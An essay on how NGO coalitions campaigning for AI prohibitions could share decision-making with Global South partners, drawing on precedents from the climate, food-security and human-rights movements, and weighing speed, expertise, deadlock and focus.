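The table lists one right that Southern partners could hold at each stage of a campaign. "In use" means some organisation has adopted a similar arrangement, which shows that it is workable but not that it leads to better results.

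| Stage | Right for Southern partners | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Put a subject to a vote before anyone drafts | Paid preparation | Proposed |
| Drafting the demand | Block a text, or publish a dissent | Translation and time | In use |
| Admitting members | Admit organisations from their own region | Uneven standards | In use |
| Choosing spokespeople | Choose who speaks at some of the main meetings | Travel and visas | Funding in use, choice proposed |
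| Negotiating | Refuse named concessions | Lost deals | Refusal to endorse in use |
| Spending | Approve the budget jointly | Slower payments | Partly in use |
| Leaving | Keep a promised grant after a disagreement | Paying a critic | Proposed |

**Framing** is probably the most valuable right, because partners who help choose the subjects have less to fight about later. Mosquera (2026), of the Ecuadorian organisation Diversa, writes in *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes* that participation means shaping how people define problems. Paradigm Initiative asked the UN to include Southern groups in agenda-setting, according to CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue* (2026). A coalition could let any three Southern partners put a subject to a vote. Partners would need time to prepare, but this need not be expensive. If ten organisations each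 spent five staff days on it at $150 a day, it would cost $7,500.

MAP-AI's working groups come close to this model. Each of the three has one co-lead from a Northern organisation and one from a Southern one, and one group may develop "bottom-up" definitions of unacceptable risk. But the groups are volunteer-based and meet monthly from October 2026 to June 2027 (Tewari, 2026, *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications*). That is easier for an organisation with a salaried policy team than for a four-person legal-aid clinic. Peace Direct, whose guide draws on a consultation with over 200 people, recommends budgeting for staff time.

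**Drafting.** The Climate Action Network's *CAN Charter* (2021) sets out two useful rules. A member that took part in developing a position can ask for a footnote recording its disagreement, and a national or regional branch can stop a statement by formally disagreeing with it. Only the power to stop a statement is a decision role, because a footnote leaves the demand unchanged. A footnote does let a campaign go ahead without pretending that everyone agreed, but opponents can quote it.

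Neither rule helps a partner that gets the text too late or can't read it. Mosquera asks for documents well in advance and consultations in several languages, and Cardama recommends a solid translation budget because English dominated Beyond 2015. Organisers should also expect to spend time on the replies, since one of that campaign's position papers received 80 pages of comments.

**Admitting members.** Organisations usually join CAN through the branch where they work, so an office in Europe does not decide which Kenyan groups may join. If an AI coalition copied this, its Northern founders could no longer recruit only partners who agree with them. Established NGOs might keep out their rivals, but CAN lets a rejected applicant apply elsewhere in the network if it discloses why the first branch turned it down.

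**Choosing spokespeople.** Beyond 2015 paid for Southern members to represent it at the UN, according to a participant quoted by CONCORD (2016). An AI coalition could also let its Southern partners choose the speaker, and give her authority to answer questions about the demands. She might attract fewer journalists than a Nobel laureate. The organisers would have to start her visa application months ahead and pay for a deputy in case the embassy refuses the visa.

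A speaker also needs a rule about whom she speaks for. CSIPM, the mechanism through which civil society takes part in the UN's Committee on World Food Security, states that it does not represent its participating organisations, which represent themselves through 11 constituencies such as fishers, landless people and Indigenous peoples. This is a less impressive but more accurate claim than speaking for the 300 million people affiliated to those organisations.

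**Negotiating.** Suppose a government offers to support a ban on self-copying AI if the coalition drops its demand for a ban on mass surveillance. Southern partners could have the right to refuse that trade. The food-security mechanism declined to endorse investment principles that governments had adopted in 2014, and later rejected the governments' guidelines on food systems, as Devex's *Civil society rejects UN committee's food systems reform guidelines* reports. Governments adopted both texts without its endorsement. A coalition that refuses a trade may therefore lose the ban it could have had.

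**Spending.** The European NGO confederation CONCORD managed Beyond 2015's money first, and the African Disability Alliance took over later. Cardama thinks this showed that an organisation anywhere can do the job if it has the skills. Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland pooled their grants, which reduced reporting and gave the campaign more freedom in how to spend the money. However, regional coordinators had to wait for their money because of bureaucracy in their host organisations, and the executive committee was not involved enough in funding decisions. A coalition should share both the management of its money and the decisions about how to spend it.

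Funding Southern NGOs can also create legal risks. About 130 countries restrict NGOs' access to foreign funding, according to research cited by Hall and colleagues, so a coalition should get local advice before it promises a grant.

**Leaving.** Peace Direct recommends flexible funding over several years, and agreeing in advance how to handle disagreements and how a partnership will end. A coalition could go further and promise that a partner that publicly opposes it or resigns will keep its grant until the agreed date. Without this promise, a partner may fail the refusal test however many votes it has. Donors might object to paying for criticism of their own campaign. The coalition could still require honest accounts and stop payments for fraud, but it could no longer use the grant to keep partners quiet.

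### Wendy Wong's case for central control

The political scientist Wendy Wong thinks that sharing the agenda widely is often a mistake. Her book *Internal Affairs* (2012) divides agenda-setting into proposing what to work on, enforcing the choice, and carrying it out. According to a review by Quarter (2014), she argues that the most successful human-rights NGOs centralise the first two and decentralise the third. Headquarters chooses the message and can stop members from using the organisation's name if they depart from that message. Members choose how to make the message persuasive at home.

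Her main example is Amnesty International. Her earlier dissertation, *Centralizing Principles* (Wong 2008), reports that from 1961 to 2001 Amnesty based its conception of human rights on four of the rights in the Universal Declaration, concerning torture, arbitrary arrest, belief and opinion. In 1973 Amnesty asked volunteers to write letters for Luiz Basilio Rossi, a Brazilian professor whom the military regime had taken away in February. He was free by October, and his wife said the police had shown her piles of letters. The volunteers could act quickly because they did not first have to debate which prisoners or rights mattered most.

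In OpenGlobalRights' *A time for change?*, Wong makes the same argument about coalitions. She writes that the landmine campaign included many groups but its leading international NGOs set a clear agenda. Campaigners for an arms trade treaty lacked a common agenda for years, until the Control Arms coalition supplied one. An AI coalition could conclude that a small group should choose two or three prohibitions, and that partners in Lagos and Jakarta should decide only how to campaign for them.

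Her evidence is suggestive but limited. The book covers seven organisations, and Quarter notes that her reasons for choosing them are unclear. A later comparison by Luxon and Wong found central agenda-setting and local implementation at both Amnesty and Greenpeace, but this shared structure may not be what made them famous. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2019), in *Targeting lethal weapons*, explains disarmament campaigns by long-standing professional ties between NGOs and individual campaigners, rather than by the power of central gatekeepers. If she is right, copying the landmine campaign's structure without those ties may achieve little.

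A coalition of independent NGOs also has much less leverage over its members than Amnesty, which can forbid a national section to use its name. A coalition member that dislikes the central demand can publish its own the same day.

The larger problem with using Wong's argument against Southern partners is that it supports central control, which need not be Northern. A committee with equal numbers from North and South could choose the demands and enforce them just as centrally. We do not know whether it would do this as well as Amnesty's London headquarters did, because Wong's leading cases had Northern centres. Wong thinks that effectiveness at the expense of representation cannot last. She proposes a clearer division of labour, in which Western NGOs use their worldwide campaigning machinery and Southern groups contribute expertise, contacts and legitimacy. That would be efficient, but if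 the Western NGOs still set the agenda, Southern groups would have much the same role as before.

Climate Advocacy Lab's *Network Changed* suggests that a campaign can combine the two approaches. It found that high-performing progressive campaigns tended to share decisions with their supporters while a central team controlled resources, framing and storytelling. This suggests that a campaign can share some decisions and still win, but it is weak evidence about what causes success, because unsuccessful campaigns may have had the same structure.

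### Speed: a ten-day comment window

A serious objection is that sharing decisions takes time. A coalition that spends six months consulting on a limit for today's AI models may finish after companies have replaced them. If the danger is as great as the coalition believes, delay could harm people in the South as much as anyone, and they might reasonably prefer a faster, less fair campaign if it worked.

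Members of Beyond 2015 said that the UN process required "supersonic reaction times", and that the campaign may have reacted too slowly on how to monitor the goals, where it had only a short time to influence governments. Its European group had to move faster than the rest to keep up with EU timetables, and had to convince other members that it had no hidden agenda.

Suppose governments publish a 30-page draft agreement on AI, in English, and allow ten days for comments. The draft bans self-copying AI, but its article on mass surveillance exempts anything a government considers necessary for national security. The table compares three ways a coalition could respond, using invented timetables.

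| | Secretariat alone | Full consultation | Mandate and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | – | – | Members vote on a mandate |
| Days 1–2 | Staff read the draft | Translators work on the draft | Panel reads the draft, translators summarise it |
| Days 3–5 | Staff write and file comments | Members send comments | Panel writes comments |
| Days 6–7 | Staff lobby governments | Members send comments | Members check them against the mandate |
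| Day 8 | Staff lobby governments | Staff combine the comments | Panel files |
| Days 9–10 | Staff lobby governments | Staff finish and file | Panel lobbies governments |
| Afterwards | Staff inform members | – | Members ratify or reject |

A Northern secretariat acting alone gains five days to lobby, and its comments will probably be clear and consistent. But its staff may treat the surveillance exemption as standard diplomatic wording. A partner whose government calls journalists a security threat would see at once that the exemption could leave the rule with little effect. The secretariat also can't honestly tell governments that its Southern members agree with what it filed.

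If it worked, full consultation could catch the problem and would give the result more authority. But five days is very little time for an organisation that has to ask its board or its members, and some of those days may fall on a weekend. Large organisations with policy staff who read English are the most likely to reply, so a process open to everyone could favour the members who already had the most influence. If a hundred members send a page each, the staff have three days to reduce a hundred pages to a few. They will decide which comments count, much as a secretariat acting alone would.

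In the third approach, members have most of the argument months earlier, when nobody is in a hurry. They adopt, by a double majority, a mandate listing what the coalition must support, may trade away and must refuse. For example, it might allow a longer deadline for small developers but rule out a general security exemption for surveillance. A panel of three Southern and three Northern members, all with deputies and paid for their time, then applies the mandate to the draft. During the two-day check, members can object only that the comments break the mandate, so nobody can reopen the whole debate.

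This keeps some time for lobbying and gives Southern partners a real say in decisions. But the draft may contain something nobody expected, such as a tax on data centres, in which case the panel could stay silent or comment under its own members' names. Later ratification is also a limited safeguard, because governments may already have used the comments by the time coalition members reject them. The coalition could withdraw the comments and replace the panel, but this would protect the next decision better than the current one. The panel could also become a small elite, so its members should serve fixed terms.

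I know of no campaign that has compared these procedures. The third as a whole is only a proposal, though parts of it exist. More than 400 members in 103 countries support the Global Encryption Coalition's short founding statement against weakening encryption. The coalition's five-member steering committee can respond quickly in its own name, and in May 2026 it answered a British government consultation on age restrictions, according to the coalition. But only one of the five, the Internet Freedom Foundation in India, is Southern, and the founding statement is too general to show which compromises the members would accept. Beyond 2015 agreed on its vision, purpose, values and criteria early, which probably made its later positions easier to write.

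The speed objection therefore holds for real surprises, when a secretariat may have to act first and explain afterwards. It does not justify leaving partners out of decisions whose dates everyone knows. Consultations for the UN's July 2026 meeting in Geneva ran for six months and drew more than 1,500 contributions, according to Mosquera, and the next meeting is already scheduled for May 2027.

### Expertise

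Some of a coalition's decisions take specialist knowledge that most NGOs lack, such as how to test for dangerous abilities, how to verify that a company has stopped training a model, or how to word a ban on self-copying AI so that developers can't avoid it by calling the copy a backup. In *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, Sidgel (2026) writes from Digital Rights Nepal that many people in the Global South understand AI mainly as a tool for generating content, and that for them ChatGPT effectively is AI. A committee with that understanding of AI could approve a technical definition without knowing what it permits.

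This is a good reason to give specialists the last word on whether a definition works, but a poor reason to let them choose what to prohibit or which exceptions to tolerate. Someone can know how a model copies itself without knowing how much police surveillance a society should accept. Northern campaigners also depend on specialists for the technical parts. The coalition could pay an expert to explain what each option would allow, then let the partners choose.

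Some of the specialists are in the South. The co-leads of MAP-AI's working groups come from organisations including Digital Futures Lab in India, Data Privacy Brasil and Research ICT Africa. Sidgel asks the UN and other funders to pay for more training, which would help in the long run but not in time for a ten-day deadline.

Partners may also need expertise in diplomacy. Beyond 2015 struggled to get members to lobby at the UN in New York, partly because they needed to know its procedures. Northern NGOs could teach the procedures, or a Southern partner could bring a lobbyist and still make the decisions herself.

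### Deadlock and vague demands

If several partners hold vetoes, members may avoid deadlock by settling for a demand that nobody could oppose, such as "AI must be safe and fair", which every government could claim to meet already. The UN climate talks are a discouraging example. According to *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny* (Petri and Karlas, 2025), the requirement for consensus among governments is the biggest obstacle to any significant reform of the talks.

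NGOs may find agreement easier, since they do not have national industries to protect. In 2013 CAN, which then had over 700 members, agreed on positions that included a new interpretation of how countries should share responsibility for climate change, according to Greenhouse Development Rights' *The Climate Action Network's “New Interpretation of CBDRRC”* (2013). This issue had long divided North and South, so the agreement is good evidence that a large mixed network can settle divisive questions, although it is less impressive because some of CAN's strongest critics had already started their own network.

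CAN's definition of consensus also helps. A position can pass if only a small minority disagrees, though the secretariat and the coordinators of the relevant working group judge what counts as small. A Southern minority might want a fixed threshold instead. If 20% of members could always block a position, for example, nobody would have to trust the secretariat's judgement, but members would be more tempted to block.

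The deadlock objection is right about general vetoes, but it is much weaker against a veto limited to two or three named questions and combined with a rule for what happens when the partners cannot agree. For example, the coalition could go ahead with the demands its members share and let them pursue the disputed one separately. A government could still exploit the disagreement, but discovering it on the day of a vote would be worse.

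### Losing focus on catastrophic risk

For people who fear that AI could kill most of humanity, the most worrying drawback of sharing decisions is a wider agenda. A coalition that adds data workers' pay, energy use and biased welfare systems to its demands will have less time for each. It may also lose the support of governments that would ban AI help with biological weapons but would never give up police surveillance. Amnesty kept to four rights for forty years, although many others were at stake. If a narrow campaign has even a slightly better chance of preventing a catastrophe, that could outweigh a great deal of unfairness within the coalition.

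A narrow agenda also has drawbacks, which may mainly affect people outside the organisation that chooses it. Amnesty mostly avoided confronting apartheid in the period of the Rossi campaign, as Wong notes, but Black South Africans might have chosen differently.

Still, I think much of this objection survives. People are entitled to organise around one danger, and leaving out others does not make a coalition unjust. It can publish its limits before it recruits anyone, so that a group concerned mainly with wages knows not to expect a campaign about them. The founders would then be making the most important decision alone, and they should say so. Within those limits, members can still share many decisions, including which catastrophes come first, what inspectors may demand of a small developer, and whether mass surveillance belongs on the list.

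Some additions also help achieve the narrow aim. If finance ministries in the South fear that a treaty will lock them out of useful AI, a promise of shared computing power might win their support for the prohibitions. Southern partners are well placed to say which additions would win support. The coalition should still treat their answer as a prediction that could be wrong, since they may overestimate how much others want what they want.

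### Separate coalitions that coordinate

Southern groups could form their own coalition instead of joining a Northern one, write their own demands, and cooperate with the Northern coalition where the two agree. Sidgel wants Southern countries to develop common positions and build alliances before the UN meeting in May 2027, and NGOs could do the same. They could start with the existing Global South Network for Trustworthy AI.

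A separate Southern coalition gives its members control of the agenda without a veto or a reserved seat. Its members can also bargain with the Northern coalition together, instead of each negotiating alone as a small grantee. They could speak more freely without a Northern funder in the room, although the money might still come from one. The disadvantages are a second secretariat to pay for and less access to decision-makers in companies and powerful governments. Southern groups would also disagree with each other. For example, an Indian group might want its country's AI industry to grow, while a Kenyan group might want a moratorium.

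The debt and climate movements split into separate networks after quarrels. AI campaigners might avoid some of the bitterness by planning their separation. Two separate coalitions could exchange drafts a month before publication, agree on which demands they share and warn each other before criticising a proposal in public. Nobody has shown that planned coordination would do better than the earlier splits. Separation looks best where the two sides disagree about the goal, since no voting rule can reconcile a campaign for safer frontier models with a campaign to halt them.

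### Endorsement campaigns with an honest label

A group with two weeks and no money for translation can write a letter and ask for signatures, which is better than setting up a Southern advisory board it has no time to consult. The letter should carry a label such as "Five people in London wrote this text. The organisations below support it but could not change it." The Global Encryption Coalition's steering committee does something similar for its own statements. Its *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* names the five organisations responsible rather than presenting the text as the work of 400 organisations.

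Even with an honest label, the writers may miss mistakes that a Southern drafter would have caught. The label would also become misleading if the same five people later used the signatures to get seats at a negotiation. They would then be making new decisions on behalf of people who had agreed only to a letter, and they should ask those people for a mandate.
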